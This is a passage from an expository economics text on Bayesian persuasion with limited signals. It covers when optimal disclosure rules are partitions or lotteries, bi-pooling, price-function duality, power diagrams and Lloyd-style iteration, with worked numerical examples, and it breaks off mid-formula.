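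If we measure the distance between two payoff functions by the largest gap between them, this claim is false, at least when states and actions lie in bounded sets. We can flatten any W over a tiny range of actions, so that two actions a and b give the sender the same payoff in every state. The narrower the range, the smaller the change to W. Then W(a,ω) − W(b,ω) is 0 in every state, which equals αG(a,ω) + βG(b,ω) with α = β = 0. So there are exceptions as close as we like to every payoff function.

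A different defence does work. Suppose the action is a single number and W and G are smooth in a. Add a small term εa·h(ω) to the sender's payoff, where h is a polynomial of degree four whose coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The new payoff is an exception only if, for some a, b, α and β,

ε(a − b)h(ω) = αG(a,ω) + βG(b,ω) − W(a,ω) + W(b,ω) for every ω.

At any five states, dividing this equation by ε(a − b) gives the five values that h would need to have, and they depend on only four numbers. As those four numbers vary, the required values form a set with no volume in five-dimensional space. The actual values of h at the five states are random with a density, so they fall in that set with probability zero. The exceptions are therefore rare in the same sense in which Kamenica and Lin call a property of payoff tables generic.

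Rare exceptions can still be common in economic models, because economists choose payoffs for their simplicity. The condition always fails when the sender cares only about the posterior mean, which is one of the most common examples.

### Finitely many actions

The theorem does not cover a receiver who chooses among a few actions, but a similar comparison of weighted payoffs still works. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, give the example of an online platform promoting a product whose quality s is uniform on [0,1]. A customer who buys gets s − 3/4, and the platform earns 1 from each sale. If the platform reveals the quality, the customer buys a quarter of the time. The platform does best by revealing only whether s is above 1/2. The average quality above 1/2 is 3/4, so the customer is just willing to buy, and the platform sells half the time.

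To see that no other rule does as well, let φ(s) be the probability that the platform recommends a purchase at quality s. The customer follows the recommendation only if E[φ(s)(s − 3/4)] is at least 0. Adding four times this quantity to the probability of a sale can't lower it, so

E[φ(s)] ≤ E[φ(s)(1 + 4(s − 3/4))] = E[φ(s)(4s − 2)].

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/2 if the platform recommends a purchase exactly when 4s − 2 is positive. Any rule that differs from this on a set of positive probability gives less. So every optimal rule is this partition, once the platform merges signals that lead to the same choice.

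The number 4 is a multiplier, and 4s − 2 corresponds to L_k − L_l. The platform is indifferent only at s = 1/2, which has probability zero.

The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test of one hypothesis against another when the chance of wrongly rejecting the first is capped. The best test rejects the first hypothesis when the likelihood of the data under the second, divided by their likelihood under the first, is above a cutoff. It needs to randomise only when the ratio is exactly at the cutoff. For the platform, the ratio is the gain from a sale, 1, divided by the customer's loss, 3/4 − s. This ratio is above 4 when s is between 1/2 and 3/4, and when s is above 3/4 the customer gains as well. The knapsack method for two actions ranks states by the same ratio.

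The prosecutor's problem has a tie, because the ratio is the same for all innocent defendants. Ties can also occur with a continuous state. Suppose the customer gains 1/4 from any product with quality of at least 3/4 and loses 1/4 from any other. The platform can still make a sale half the time by recommending all the good products and any third of the others, which it can choose at random. The customer's payoff is a step function. If it were real analytic on a connected state space, a tie on a set of positive probability would extend to every quality.

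The same reasoning covers any finite number of actions, provided that some rule recommending the same actions would make the receiver strictly prefer to follow each recommendation. Each recommended action has a weighted payoff, equal to W plus multiples of the differences between the receiver's payoff from that action and from the alternatives. If an optimal policy mixes two actions on a set of states with positive probability, their weighted payoffs must be equal on that set. If the payoffs are real analytic, this equality extends to every state, so the difference between the sender's payoffs from the two actions is everywhere a combination of the receiver's payoff differences.

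Indifference is harder to rule out when the receiver has more actions. The platform's customer has only one payoff difference, s − 3/4, and no multiple of it equals 1 at every quality. But if a receiver has three actions and switches between them when the posterior mean passes 40 and 80, its payoff differences can be ω − 40 and ω − 80. Subtracting the second from the first gives 40 in every state, so a sender who cares only about the action can be indifferent in every state.

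## Where the analyticity argument fails: payoffs that depend only on an average

Moment persuasion, where the receiver's action is the posterior average of g(ω) and the sender's payoff W(a) depends only on that action, is never in generic position. One example is a school that cares only about its students' job placements, when employers care only about expected ability. Malamud and colleagues call moment persuasion the "most important example" in their 2021 paper, but the half of their theorem that rules out randomising does not apply to it.

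The previous section showed this for a receiver who matches the posterior mean. It holds for every g because, for any two different actions a and b, the state cancels out of G(a,ω) − G(b,ω) = b − a, and the constant W(a) − W(b) is always a multiple of b − a. If the action is a vector, the same argument works with one coefficient for each component.

The failure of generic position does not by itself show that a randomised rule can be optimal. Suppose the sender's payoff is W = aω² and the receiver's action a matches the posterior mean. This problem is in generic position. Malamud and colleagues point out that extra actions can turn such a problem into moment persuasion. Add a second receiver whose action a₂ is the posterior average of ω², and write the sender's payoff as a₁a₂, where a₁ is the first receiver's action. The rewritten problem is no longer in generic position, but every disclosure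 rule earns the same as before, so every optimal rule is still a partition.

### A polynomial payoff with a randomised optimum

In other cases the conclusion fails too. Suppose ω is uniform on [0,1], the receiver's action is the posterior mean, the sender has two signals, and

W(a) = −(a − 0.4)²(a − 0.6)².

This is a polynomial, so smoothness is not an issue. The payoff is 0 at the actions 0.4 and 0.6 and negative everywhere else.

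The sender can reach 0 with a lottery that sends "high" with probability 0.7 when ω is above 1/2 and with probability 0.3 when it is below. The posterior mean is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6 after "high" and 0.4 after "low". The sender does equally well with a partition, sending "high" when ω is between 0.35 and 0.85 and "low" otherwise. The "high" cell has mean 0.6 and probability 1/2, so the "low" cell has mean 0.4.

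| Rule | Actions | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.5 | −0.0001 |
| Cut at 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | −0.0028 |
| Cut at 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.6 | −0.0045 |
| Full disclosure | ω | −0.0109 |
| "High" with probability 0.7 above 1/2 and 0.3 below | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 |
| "High" from 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 |

Every partition into two intervals does worse than revealing nothing. A cut always puts the two means 1/2 apart, which is too far for this sender. Suppose the cut c is at most 1/2 (the other case is symmetric). The lower action is then at most 0.25, where the sender loses at least 0.0027, so the total loss is above 0.0001 unless c is below about 0.04. If c is that low, the lower action is close to 0, where the sender loses almost 0.05, and the upper action is still close to 0.5.

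The sender has many other optimal rules, because any rule is optimal if "high" has probability 1/2 and the mean state given "high" is 0.6. For example, the sender could say "high" with probability 0.2 + 0.6ω in state ω, and so randomise in every state.

### Ties that survive small changes

With finitely many states and actions, Kamenica and Lin could dismiss ties as coincidences in the payoff table. Here a small change in W moves the two best actions slightly but leaves the tie in place. Add 0.04(a − 1/2)³ to the payoff, for example. With x = a − 1/2, the new payoff is a linear function of a minus

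(x² − 0.02x − 0.0102)².

The linear part of the payoff has the same average under every rule, because the posterior means always average to 1/2. So the sender wants the squared part to be zero, which happens at actions of about 0.409 and 0.611. The sender can produce these means with a partition, by sending "high" when the state is between 0.386 and 0.837, and infinitely many lotteries also produce them.

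The same is true of any continuous payoff that stays within 0.00001 of W at every action. Of the straight lines that never go below the graph of such a payoff, the one that is lowest at 0.5 still touches the graph at one point on each side of 0.5. These two points are less than 1/2 apart, so the sender can reach both with either a partition or a lottery.

The tie depends on the prior. If ω is uniform on [0.3, 0.7], a cut at 1/2 gives means of 0.4 and 0.6, and no other two-signal rule does. If the prior is narrower still, the sender can't get the means as far apart as it wants.

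Adding εaω² to W, for a small nonzero ε, makes the payoff depend slightly on the state and also removes the tie. The payoffs are then in generic position, so the theorem applies and every optimal rule is a partition, once the sender merges signals that lead to the same action. If ε is positive, the sender does best by saying "low" on an interval close to [0.15, 0.65]. If ε is negative, it says "high" on an interval close to [0.35, 0.85]. But the lottery falls short of the best partition by only about 0.005|ε|.

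In *Assortative Information Disclosure*, Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2020) attribute the familiar advice to pool whole intervals of states to the fact that linear payoffs are a special case, and add that a non-generic case can still be important.

### When two actions share a tangent plane

The previous section's perturbation argument still gives a useful condition. It showed that a sender can mix signals k and l on a set I only if their full values L_k and L_l are equal there. In moment persuasion the multiplier depends only on the action, and the full value becomes

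L_k(ω) = W(a(k)) + ∇W(a(k)) · (g(ω) − a(k)),

where ∇W is the gradient, the vector of W's derivatives. This is the height, at the point g(ω), of the plane that touches the graph of W at a(k). So the sender is indifferent between two signals in the states where their tangent planes have the same height.

Then (∇W(a(k)) − ∇W(a(l)))·g(ω) must be constant on I. Suppose that the components of g and the constant 1 are linearly independent on every set of positive probability. Then the two gradients are equal and the constant is zero, so W has the same tangent plane at a(k) and a(l). If no two distinct actions share a tangent plane, every optimal rule is a partition after the sender merges signals that lead to the same action.

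The independence condition holds when g(ω) = ω and the prior has a density, because no set of positive volume lies in a plane. When g is a single function, the condition requires that g is not constant on any set of positive probability. If g equals 1 for states above 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the condition fails, and the problem effectively has only two states.

The simplest way to rule out shared tangent planes is to require that different actions always have different gradients. W = a₁a₂ meets this requirement because its gradient is (a₂, a₁). This is essentially the payoff in Rayo and Segal's model of prospects, where they suspected that randomising was unnecessary. With K signals and a prior that has a density, randomising there lowers the payoff, unless it is only between signals that lead to the same action.

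Malamud and Schrimpf note that when the action is a single number, the gradient requirement forces W to be convex or concave throughout. The tangent condition covers many more functions, including any W that is strictly convex up to some point and strictly concave after it. Such a W can have the same slope at two actions only if the slope rises and then falls back between them. The graph is then above the first action's tangent line when it reaches the second action, so the two actions have different tangent lines. Every optimal rule is therefore a partition, again after merging.

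An optimal rule can mix two actions only if they share a tangent plane and W never rises above the straight line between the two points of contact. If W did rise above the line, the sender could raise the average payoff by moving some of the states behind one signal, chosen at random, to the other. The first signal's action would stay the same, and the second's would shift to a point where W is above the line. When the action is a single number, W must therefore be concave, then convex, then concave again, as it is when it has peaks at 0.4 and 0.6.

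Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024, *The persuasion duality*) use the same test for a sender with unlimited signals. They prove that if no two actions meet it, the optimal policy is unique and partitions the state space into convex sets, provided that the prior has a density and the set of possible averages is convex. They also show that a slightly weaker condition is necessary, because if it fails, some prior has an optimal policy of a different form.

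Shared tangent planes persist under small changes in W, as a count of equations shows. If the action has M components, a pair of actions has 2M unknowns, and sharing a tangent plane imposes M equations for the gradient and one for the height. With M = 1, there are two equations in two unknowns, so the solutions are isolated points that move slightly when W changes. With M = 2, there are three equations in four unknowns, so the pairs usually form curves.

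### At most two means per interval

Even if the sender faces ties, *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that some optimal policy divides the state space into intervals when the state is a single number with an atomless prior and the payoff depends only on the posterior mean. On some intervals, the sender reveals the state. On each of the others, it reveals which interval the state is in and at most one further binary signal, so the interval leads to at most two posterior means. They call this bi-pooling, and note that Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack found the same structure independently.

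The proof uses the distribution of posterior means. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the state and G that of the posterior means. A disclosure rule can produce G if and only if F and G have the same mean and, for every x, the area under G up to x is no larger than the area under F up to x. If the areas are equal at x, the sender never pools states below x with states above it, so the points of equality separate the intervals.

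Suppose one of these intervals leads to three posterior means. The sender can take probability from the middle mean and split it between the outer two so that the average stays the same, or do the reverse. The area condition has slack inside the interval, so both changes are possible if they are small. The expected payoff changes linearly, so at least one direction does not lower it. The sender can continue in that direction until one mean has no probability left or the interval breaks into two.

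None of these steps creates a new posterior mean, so the argument also works for a sender with K signals. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) describes the result the same way when there are finitely many means. It divides the line into finitely many intervals and either collapses each interval to its mean or turns it into two points.

For a uniform prior, Arieli and colleagues show that an interval can produce two means if they lie on opposite sides of its midpoint and are no more than half its length apart, and only then. Cutting the interval at a single point puts the means exactly that far apart. Bringing them closer requires either randomizing or using a cell made of two separate pieces.

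Both kinds of blurring have drawbacks. Every bi-pooling policy can take the form of a partition in which one signal covers an interval, such as 0.35 to 0.85 in the example, and the other covers the states on both sides of it. States above 0.85 then get the "low" signal, although they are the best. Arieli and colleagues note that banks might sue a rating agency that gave riskier banks a better rating than theirs. To avoid this, the sender can use a lottery in which higher states are always at least as likely to get the better signal. In the example, the sender would say "low" with probability 5/8 and "high" with probability 3/8 when ω is below 0.8, and always "high" otherwise.

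An optimal policy can be both deterministic and monotone in this sense only if the sender never needs two means from one interval. In the example, a sender with two signals who insists on both properties can do no better than reveal nothing. So a sender may have good reason to randomise even though a partition would earn the same payoff.

We can't simplify the result further, because Arieli and colleagues show that every bi-pooling distribution of means is the only optimum for some continuous payoff.

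When the payoff depends on several averages, the limit of two no longer holds. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that, for a smooth payoff and a prior with a density, some optimal policy divides the states into convex regions such that no mean produced within a region is a weighted average of the others. In two dimensions, this still allows infinitely many means in a region, like the points on a circle. They suggested that a finer division might reduce the number of means per region to at most one more than the number of dimensions. Wang (2026) proves this bound in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* when the boundaries of the regions have probability zero. In two dimensions, each region then produces at most three means, which form a triangle.

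### Prices and tangent planes

How can a sender be sure that a policy is optimal without comparing it with every other? Piotr Dworczak and Giorgio Martini proposed a test in 2019 that uses what they call a price function. It is a convex function p that is never below W. For any disclosure rule,

E[W(a)] ≤ E[p(a)] ≤ E[p(ω)],

where a is the posterior mean. The left inequality holds because p is at least W, and the right one because p is convex and averaging states can only lower the average of a convex function. The bound E[p(ω)] is the same for every rule. So any rule that reaches it is optimal.

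In the 0.4/0.6 example, the price function is p = 0. It is convex, never below W, and equal to W at exactly the two actions the sender uses. This proves that the lottery and the partition are optimal and that the sender could not gain from more signals.

The name comes from an analogy in which Dworczak and Kolotilin treat the states as raw materials and the sender as a producer who combines them into posteriors that earn income. A wholesaler offers to buy each material, at prices high enough that the producer sells everything. If prices were not convex, the producer could earn more by pooling materials before selling them, so the wholesaler may as well offer convex prices.

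For a differentiable W, we can take the price function to be the maximum of the tangent planes to W at the actions the sender uses. Finding the highest plane at a state is the same as choosing the signal with the largest L_k. Each action's pooling region is the set of states where its plane is highest. If two actions have different planes, their regions overlap only along a boundary, which has probability zero if the prior has a density. If two actions share a plane, they share the whole region, and the sender can divide it between them in any way that gives the right means.

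The price function also works when the payoff depends on several averages. The 2019 draft by Dworczak and Kolotilin (*The Persuasion Duality*) covers the payoff W = a₁a₂. If the prior is symmetric between the two coordinates, the price function (a₁ + a₂)²/4 shows that a sender with unlimited signals should reveal only the sum ω₁ + ω₂. This function exceeds a₁a₂ by (a₁ − a₂)²/4, so it equals the payoff when a₁ = a₂, which symmetry guarantees if the receiver knows only the sum. Wang shows that for a uniform prior on the unit square, this policy is the only optimal one, up to relabeling the signals.

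A sender with K signals still assigns each state to the highest tangent plane, but these planes may not form a price function. Take W = a², a uniform state and two signals. The tangent lines at 0.25 and 0.75 meet at a = 0.5, where their height is 0.1875 but W is 0.25. Because of this gap, the sender would gain from a third signal. The duality can therefore prove a K-signal rule optimal only when extra signals would not help the sender.

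### Convex cells in the 2021 and 2022 versions

According to Proposition 10 in the 2021 version of Malamud and colleagues' paper, every cell of an optimal partition with K signals in moment persuasion is convex if g(ω) = ω and the state space is convex. The proposition also covers other one-to-one functions g, and it puts no condition on the gradient of W. The 0.4/0.6 example contradicts it, because a convex set of numbers is an interval and no partition into two intervals is optimal there.

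The mistake can arise from the paper's description of each cell as the set of all states where its own L_k is at least as large as any other. If the tangent planes differ, this set is bounded by flat surfaces and is convex. If two signals share a plane, the set is the same for both, and in the example it is all of [0,1]. Each actual cell is then only part of that set and need not be convex.

In the 2022 version, for a sender with unlimited signals, Malamud and Schrimpf add the missing condition that different actions always have different gradients. Under this condition, they show in Proposition 1 that every pool, meaning the set of states that lead to the same signal, is convex. Without it, they show only that for some optimal policy, the union of all pools with the same gradient is convex. In the example, the slope of W is 0 at both 0.4 and 0.6, and the union of the two cells is the whole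 interval, which is convex.

The new condition is stronger than necessary. Two actions with equal gradients have parallel tangent planes. If the planes differ, the lower one is never the highest, so the sender would not use its action. Only pairs with the same plane can lead to cells that are not convex. Malamud and Schrimpf acknowledge that their condition is much stronger than the one Dworczak and Martini used for a one-dimensional state, which roughly requires that W plus any linear function has at most one local maximum. The payoff in the example violates even this weaker condition because it has two local maxima.

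The 2021 version also conjectures that the optimal policy is unique for generic W when the number of signals is unlimited. When the state is a single number, this is false too. The sender in the example can say "high" when the state is between 0.35 and 0.85, or "low" when it is between 0.15 and 0.65, and no policy with more signals does better than either. Every continuous payoff within 0.00001 of W also has more than one optimal partition, so uniqueness fails on an open set of payoffs.

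## What the optimal partition looks like

An optimal partition sends each state to the signal with the highest full value L_k, the same quantity that shows when a sender can mix two signals. Malamud and colleagues prove this for every optimal partition. If some of the states in cell k had a higher L_l, the sender could gain by moving a few of them to signal l. So in almost every state of cell k,

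W(a(k),ω) − x_k G(a(k),ω) ≥ W(a(l),ω) − x_l G(a(l),ω) for every other signal l.

On the border between two cells, the two sides are equal.

This rule is circular. The cells determine the receiver's actions through the response condition, the actions and cells determine the multipliers x_k, and the multipliers determine the cells. An optimal partition is a fixed point of this process, but so are some partitions that are not optimal.

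The borders can be curved. Suppose the state is a point (ω₁, ω₂) spread evenly over the unit square, the receiver's action a is the posterior mean of ω₁, and the sender has two signals and the payoff W = aω₂². The sender gains more from a high action when ω₂ is high. L_2 − L_1 is a positive multiple of ω₂² + bω₁ − c, where b and c are constants and b is positive, so the border is part of a parabola. The curve bulges upwards and the cell for the higher action lies above it, so that cell isn't convex. If we plot ω₂² instead of ω₂, the border becomes straight.

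### Flat borders and convex cells

In moment persuasion with g(ω) = ω, L_k is the tangent plane to W at a(k). The difference between two of these planes is

L_k(ω) − L_l(ω) = (∇W(a(k)) − ∇W(a(l)))·ω + constant.

Suppose different actions always have different gradients. Then the vector in front of ω is not zero, so the states where L_k is at least L_l are exactly those on one side of a flat surface. Cell k is the part of Ω on the correct side of all K − 1 such surfaces, apart from borders, which have probability zero if the prior has a density. Each side of a flat surface is convex, and so is any intersection of convex sets, so every cell is convex if Ω is.

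The same inequalities put the cells in order. Take a state ω in cell k and a state ω′ in cell l. Then L_k(ω) ≥ L_l(ω) and L_l(ω′) ≥ L_k(ω′), and adding the two gives

(∇W(a(k)) − ∇W(a(l)))·(ω − ω′) ≥ 0.

When the state is a single number, this means that the slope of W at the receiver's action never falls as the state rises.

The payoff W = a₁a₂, from the model of prospects, meets the gradient condition. Suppose the prior is uniform on the unit square and the sender has two signals. Since a₁a₂ = ((a₁ + a₂)/2)² − ((a₁ − a₂)/2)², the sender gains from separating states by the sum of their coordinates and loses from separating them by the difference. Its best policy is to cut the square along the line ω₁ + ω₂ = 1, which leads to the actions (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3) and a payoff of 5/18 ≈ 0.278. Revealing nothing and revealing everything both earn 0.25. Revealing the exact sum, which is the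 best policy with unlimited signals, earns about 0.292, so with two signals the sender gets two thirds of the possible gain over revealing nothing.

### Intervals

On a line, a convex cell is an interval. For convex W there is also a direct argument for using intervals, which Lyu and colleagues credit to Ivanov. Take any rule with K signals and list the signals in order of their posterior means. Give the lowest states to the first signal, the next lowest to the second, and so on, keeping the probability of each signal the same. For every j, the j lowest signals now cover the lowest possible states, so their combined mean can't have risen. The posterior means are therefore at least as spread out as before, and because W is convex, its average can't have fallen. This is why, with W = a², a clean cut at 1/2 beat the rule that sent the wrong signal one time in five.

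Lyu and colleagues show that intervals are also optimal for an S-shaped payoff, which is convex up to some point and concave after it. Here the sender wants to separate low states and pool high ones. Suppose the state is uniform on [0,1] and W = 3a² − 2a³, which changes from convex to concave at 1/2. With unlimited signals, the sender reveals every state below 1/4, pools the rest and earns about 0.526. With two signals, the best cut is at 0.211, which earns 0.524. Revealing everything, revealing nothing and cutting at 1/2 all earn 0.5. Lyu and colleagues prove that, whenever the best policy with unlimited signals has this form, the last cut with K signals is never above the point where that policy starts pooling.

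### Dual expectations

Where should the cuts be? Let a < b be the actions in two neighbouring intervals, and let c be the cut between them. The tangent lines at a and b must cross at c, so

W(a) + W′(a)(c − a) = W(b) + W′(b)(c − b).

Solving for c gives a ratio of two differences. The top is bW′(b) − W(b) minus the same expression at a, and the bottom is W′(b) − W′(a). Since the derivative of xW′(x) − W(x) is xW″(x), we can write this as

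c = ∫ xW″(x)dx / ∫ W″(x)dx, with both integrals running from a to b.

So each cut is an average of the points between the two neighbouring actions, weighted by the curvature of the payoff. Each action is an average of the states between the two neighbouring cuts, weighted by the prior. Lyu and colleagues call this property dual expectations. If W is concave over part of the range, some of the weights are negative, but the formula still holds.

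Intervals tend to be narrow where states are likely and where W curves sharply, because information is most valuable there. Suppose the prior is uniform, K = 2 and W = a³, so that curvature grows in proportion to a. The two conditions give c = 1/√3, or about 0.577. The upper interval is narrower even though all states are equally likely, because W curves more sharply there. The expected value of W is 0.2212 with this cut, compared with 0.2188 for a cut at 1/2.

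These conditions are necessary for an optimum but not always sufficient. Lyu and colleagues show that only one partition satisfies them if the prior density and the curvature of W are both log-concave (their logarithms are concave). The uniform, normal and exponential densities are all log-concave. When both are log-concave, the intervals get wider with distance from the narrowest one, which may be at one end of the state space.

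With a log-concave prior, the formula also shows how two senders with different interests would grade the same product. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a buyer sees a signal about a product's value and decides whether to buy it at a fixed price once a random extra cost is known. The signals can be designed by the buyer, who wants to make good purchases, or by the seller, who wants to make a sale. If the density of the extra cost is log-concave, the seller's cuts and posterior means are all lower than the buyer's. The seller gains little from distinguishing among the best products, because buyers would almost certainly buy them anyway.

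Fuel ratings for cars are another example. Drivers whose cars are very efficient respond strongly to small differences in rated efficiency, so a government that wants less driving should report those differences less precisely. In a numerical solution, the class for the most efficient cars is wider than the next one, and the US emissions ratings for 2023 have the same pattern.

#### Why the sender would still like to lie

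The sender is usually not indifferent between the two actions in a state at the cut, because L_k also counts how including that state changes the receiver's action in the other states with the same signal. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1], the receiver chooses the posterior mean, and the sender wants an action of 1.25ω, with payoff −(a − 1.25ω)². The sender's average payoff is 1.5 times the average of a², plus a constant, so with two signals the best cut is at 1/2, with actions of 0.25 and 0.75. In the state at the cut, the sender wants an action of 0.625 and therefore prefers 0.75 to 0.25.

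In state 0.45, however, the sender would like an action of about 0.56 and so would rather send the high signal. Without commitment, the cut would have to be at 1/3, where the sender's preferred action is halfway between the two that the signals induce. Lyu and colleagues compare the two problems for any degree of exaggeration and find that the degree affects the cuts only under cheap talk.

### What an extra signal adds

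When the state is uniform on [0,1] and W = a², the best partition has K equal intervals. Each cut is halfway between the neighbouring actions because W has constant curvature, and each action is halfway between the neighbouring cuts because the state is uniform.

The sender's payoff is the variance of the posterior mean plus a constant. The state has variance 1/12, and its variance within an interval of width 1/K is 1/(12K²), so the signals capture a share 1 − 1/K² of the variance.

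| Signals | Share captured | Added by the last signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | |
| 2 | 75% | 75 points |
| 3 | 88.9% | 13.9 points |
| 4 | 93.75% | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 96% | 2.25 points |
| 10 | 99% | 0.2 points |

Each extra signal adds less than the one before, but with finitely many states, the last useful signal could be worth more than earlier ones. With the same uniform state and W = a³, two signals capture 77% of the gain from full disclosure, close to the figure for W = a².

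### Improving a partition step by step

The circular conditions suggest a method for finding a good partition. Start with any K cells and repeat two steps.

1. Work out the mean state in each cell, which is the receiver's action.
2. Send each state to the signal whose tangent plane, drawn at that mean, is highest.

If W is convex, this never lowers the sender's payoff. Let a(k) be the old actions and a′(k) the new ones. Then

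E[W(a(k))] = E[L_k(ω)] ≤ E[max_l L_l(ω)] ≤ E[W(a′(k))].

The equality holds because the average of a plane over a cell is its height at the cell's mean, where it touches W. The first inequality holds because the second step picks the highest plane in each state. The last inequality holds because the average of each plane over its new cell is its height at a′(k), and a convex W is never below its tangent planes. Lyu and colleagues use the same chain of inequalities to prove that an optimal cut must be where the tangent lines cross.

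When W = a², the tangent line at a(k) is the highest one in the states closest to a(k), so the method is Stuart Lloyd's algorithm for rounding measurements to a few levels, known in statistics as k-means clustering. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the first cut is at 0.2. The means of the two intervals are 0.1 and 0.6, so the next cut is at their midpoint, 0.35. The following cuts are at 0.425 and 0.4625, and each step halves the distance to the best cut at 1/2.

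If W isn't convex, the method can lower the sender's payoff. With W = −a², the highest tangent line at each state belongs to the mean furthest from that state. A sender who starts with an almost uninformative rule, with means of 0.49 and 0.51, moves in one step to a partition that splits the states at 1/2. The payoff falls from −0.2501 to −0.3125, while the optimal policy, revealing nothing, earns −0.25.

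Even with a convex payoff, the method can stop before it reaches the best partition. Suppose the state is equally likely to be in [0, 0.1], [0.4, 0.5] or [0.9, 1], and is uniform within each range. Let W = a² and K = 2. A cut at 0.375 separates the lowest range, with mean 0.05, from the other two, with combined mean 0.7. The midpoint between these means is again 0.375, so the method stops there with a payoff of 0.3275. A cut at 0.6 pools the two lower ranges, which are closer together, and gives a payoff of 0.3425.

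Lyu and colleagues check for this by running the iteration twice, once from cuts near 0 and once from cuts near 1. If both runs end at the same partition, no other partition meets the conditions, so that partition must be optimal. In the example with three ranges, the run from below ends at 0.375 and the run from above at 0.6.

In two dimensions the method can stop at a suboptimal partition even with a uniform prior. Suppose the state space is the unit square, W = |a|², and there are four signals. If the sender starts with four equal vertical strips, every state is already closest to the mean of its own strip, so the partition doesn't change. The strips capture 47% of the variance, while four equal squares capture 75%.

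### Power diagrams

When the sender assigns each state to the signal whose plane is highest there, the cells form a power diagram. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* defines a power diagram with a set of points s_k, called sites, and a weight w_k for each. The cell of site k contains the states ω for which |ω − s_k|² − w_k is smallest. If we expand the square, the term |ω|² is the same for every site, so the smallest value belongs to the site with the largest 2s_k·ω − |s_k|² + w_k, whose graph is a plane. In the sender's problem, the site for signal k is half the gradient of W at a(k).

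If all the weights are equal, the cells form a Voronoi diagram, in which each state belongs to its nearest site. This happens for W = |a|², where the sites are the posterior means. For other payoffs, a site need not lie in its own cell, and the border between two cells is perpendicular to the line joining their sites, not the line joining their posterior means. Changing a cell's weight shifts its borders without rotating them. K sites and K weights describe the whole partition, so the search for the best one involves only a few numbers.

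Every partition of a line into intervals is a power diagram, but in two or more dimensions some convex partitions are not. *Semi-discrete convex order and Laguerre tessellation fitting* (Bourne, Gallouët and colleagues, 2026) gives the geometric reason, which a round state space with four cells can illustrate. Suppose one cell is a small equilateral triangle in the middle, and a straight wall runs from each of its corners to the rim, separating the three outer cells. In a power diagram, the planes of the two outer cells on either side of a wall have the same height along the whole line through that wall. Where two of these lines cross, all three outer planes are equally high, so the third line must pass through the same point. This happens if the walls point straight away from the centre. If they all slant slightly to the left, the three lines don't meet at one point and the partition isn't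 a power diagram, although all four cells are still convex.

### Partitions that no other rule can beat

The best partition for a sender depends on their payoff function W. We can also ask which K-signal rules are worth considering when the payoff could be any convex function. This covers everyone who uses the signals to make their own decision, because their best expected payoff is always a convex function of the posterior. We say one rule is better than another if it is at least as good for every convex payoff and strictly better for some.

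*The Extreme Points of Fusions* shows that, if the prior has a density, any rule with K signals that is not a partition into convex cells is worse than some such partition with at most K signals. For instance, a person who can remember only K categories has no reason to use any but convex ones, even if they could assign experiences to categories at random.

*Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026) narrows the convex partitions down to hierarchical power diagrams. It assumes that there are finitely many possible facts, that the state ω is a vector of their probabilities produced by some source of information, and that the prior on these vectors gives probability zero to every flat slice of the state space. Under these assumptions, no rule with at most K signals is better than a given rule if and only if the given rule is a hierarchical power diagram with exactly K cells.

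To make a hierarchical power diagram, we start with a power diagram and divide some of its cells with further power diagrams, as many times as needed. For example, cutting a square down the middle and then cutting only the left half across makes three cells that aren't a power diagram, since the long cut is straight where the short one meets it. Bending the long cut slightly at that point gives a nearly identical power diagram. Bourne and colleagues prove that the hierarchical diagrams are exactly the limits of ordinary ones with the same cell probabilities.

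Whitmeyer compares the hierarchy to the categories of an online shop such as Amazon, which divides children's books by subject and then subdivides the books on geography and cultures. The cuts at each level inform a decision that matters more than all the decisions informed by later cuts.

This structure adds no restriction when the state is a single number, because every partition into intervals is a power diagram and dividing the intervals further only gives more intervals. The best choice among partitions into K intervals therefore depends entirely on W. In two or more dimensions, some convex partitions can be ruled out without knowing W.

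The round state space with slanted walls is an example when the prior is uniform. The sender can swap small, equally likely patches of states across the walls and across the sides of the triangle. Because the walls slant, the sender can choose swaps that push the three outer means directly away from the centre, while the middle cell keeps its mean and every signal keeps its probability. A receiver could recover the old signals by randomly relabelling a few of the new ones, so the new partition is better. If the walls pointed straight outwards, symmetrical swaps could only push the outer means sideways.

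Whitmeyer uses a similar proof, fixing the probabilities of the K signals and considering every list of posterior means that some rule can produce. These lists form a convex set whose corners come from the hierarchical power diagrams. A list that isn't a corner is the average of two others, so the sender can produce it by tossing a coin to choose between two different rules and keeping the result hidden. In some states, the resulting rule randomizes between two signals. The sender can then pull their means directly apart by sorting a few of those states between the two signals, which improves the rule without an extra signal.

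At a corner, only one assignment of states to signals produces the means, and any improvement has to split a cell. So a hierarchical power diagram with K cells can't be improved with K signals, but it always can with K + 1. Bourne and colleagues independently found the same description of the corners while studying steel. X-rays can reveal the volume and centre of mass of each grain in a piece of metal, but not its shape. Bourne and colleagues prove that the volumes and centres determine all the shapes if the grains form a hierarchical power diagram.

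Whitmeyer shows that for a single decision with finitely many actions, the best rule is always an ordinary power diagram if at least K of the actions are each strictly best for some posterior. The later levels of a hierarchy therefore matter only to someone who ranks several decisions in order of importance.

These results need not hold for a sender whose payoff isn't convex, such as the one who wants posterior means of 0.4 and 0.6 and gets a lower payoff if they are further apart.

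### When there is little uncertainty

Outside moment persuasion, the cells can be curved or consist of several separate pieces. Malamud and colleagues show that these complications disappear when the state can vary only a little. They multiply the state by a small number ε in both players' payoffs and let ε go to zero. In the limit, the receiver's action depends only on the posterior mean, and the sender's payoff becomes quadratic.

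Let a*(ω) be the action of a receiver who knows the state. When the state is a single number, the quantity that matters is

D = (second derivative of W(a*(ω),ω) in ω) − W_ωω(a*(ω),ω),

where W_ωω is the second derivative of W when the action stays fixed. D measures how much the sender gains when the receiver's action follows the state. In several dimensions D is a matrix. The limiting cells send ω to the signal k with the largest

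M_k·Dω − ½M_k·DM_k,

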